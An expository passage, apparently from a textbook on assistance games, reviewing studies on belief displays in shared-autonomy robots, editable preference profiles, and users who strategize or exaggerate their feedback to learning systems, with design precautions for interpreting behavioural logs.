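The theory of assistance games assumes that the human can work out what the assistant believes. Few users can do that, but the assistant can show them what it believes. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*. A person steered a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guessed the target and helped. In studies with 25 people online and 10 in person, participants gave less input when a screen showed the probability the robot assigned to each target.

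Because people behaved differently with the screen, the researchers also changed how the robot interprets them. They had assumed that a person with target θ prefers inputs that bring the arm closer to θ and take little effort. With the screen on, they multiply the effort term by b(θ), the probability that the robot already gives to θ:

cost = change in distance to θ + b(θ) × effort.

A person has little reason to push the robot unless they see that it has the wrong target.

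Suppose a fork and a spoon lie side by side, and the screen shows 80% for the fork. The person pushes the joystick in a direction that brings the arm equally close to both. Under the old model, the push changes nothing and the robot stays at 80%. Under the new one, with a push of size 1 and the probability of an input proportional to exp(−cost), the fork's share becomes

0.8e^(−0.8) / (0.8e^(−0.8) + 0.2e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.69.

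The robot becomes less sure of the fork because someone who wanted it would probably have let go.

Twelve people then tried three kitchen tasks with no screen, with the screen and the old model, and with the screen and the new model. On all three tasks, they needed fewer inputs with the screen and the new model, and they rated that combination higher for control and prediction. The study is small, but it directly tests the central recommendation that when the interface changes what users know, the assistant should change how it interprets their inputs.

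A display can also help when the human's choices are ambiguous. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably cares about small classes, not alphabetical order, but a statistical model could attribute the choice to either. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model finds a short list of things that might matter in a domain, such as emotional depth in movies. After each choice, the system shows in plain language what it would infer. The user can confirm or delete each statement or, in another version, change it, for instance from "like" to "indifferent". In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on movies, these edits improved predictions of later choices, and participants preferred the resulting profiles.

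The user has to read the statements, and the system can only show preferences that are on its list. A display might also persuade people instead of informing them, if they accept a plausible guess they would not have thought of themselves. This last risk is an inference. Prediction accuracy alone would not reveal it, because people may then choose in line with the guess they accepted.

### Reading behavioral logs as partly messages

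Many systems learn from clicks, edits and ratings that users produce while doing something else. Designers tend to interpret this data literally, but users who know that a system learns from them have a reason to use their clicks as signals to the system.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a music player and 750 participants. All heard random songs from the same pool, and only the instructions differed. Participants who were told that the algorithm gave more weight to likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that it gave more weight to listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations afterward rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. The evidence that people exaggerated their listening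 times was weak.

In a survey after the experiment, nearly half the participants said they changed their behavior on real platforms to influence recommendations. Some ignored songs they liked so the platform wouldn't recommend too many of the same kind. An assistant that interprets this behavior literally would conclude they disliked those songs.

Exaggeration leads to a simpler error. In the desk example with equal penalties, the human's best policy was a = 1.2θ, so a person whose θ is 10 centimeters sets the desk at 12. An assistant that takes this setting literally overestimates θ by 20%. More data doesn't help, because averaging more noisy measurements brings the estimate closer to 12, not 10. Dividing by 1.2 gives the right answer for this person, but it gives 8.3 for someone with the same θ who sets the desk where they want it. If half of all users exaggerate, dividing everyone's settings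 by 1.1 leaves estimates about 9% too high for those who exaggerate and 9% too low for those who don't.

Whether such an error matters depends on the decision. If someone exaggerates every preference by 20%, an assistant that takes them literally will still rank their options correctly. But prices aren't exaggerated, so an assistant that buys things for this person would be willing to pay 20% too much for each improvement.

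Designers cannot simply take the correction from theory, because real teachers do not teach optimally. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool had some participants train an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session of the ultimatum game. Some of these participants would make the proposals themselves. They could have profited from accepting unfair offers, both immediately and in the later session, when the AI would accept unfair offers from them. Participants rejected unfair offers instead. The researchers conclude that people who train an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation.

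These games also differ from assistance games because the players' interests can conflict. Once a system serves many people or has aims of its own, some users can gain by misleading it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that people who rate an AI's responses may do better by misreporting their preferences if they understand how the system combines everyone's ratings. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) models users who decide what data to release based on what they expect the learner to infer from it. In the model in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), users distort their ratings to improve what the system recommends to others, and nobody ends up worse off.

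Theory and these experiments suggest some precautions, though none of the studies tests them together. Designers can record what users knew about the system when they acted, and keep logs from different versions separate. They can also randomly vary the explanation users receive, as Cen and colleagues did, to measure how much behavior depends on it. Data from users who know that nothing will learn from them could serve as a baseline, but Treiman and colleagues' results suggest choosing people who have never trained the system, because those who have may keep teaching out of habit.
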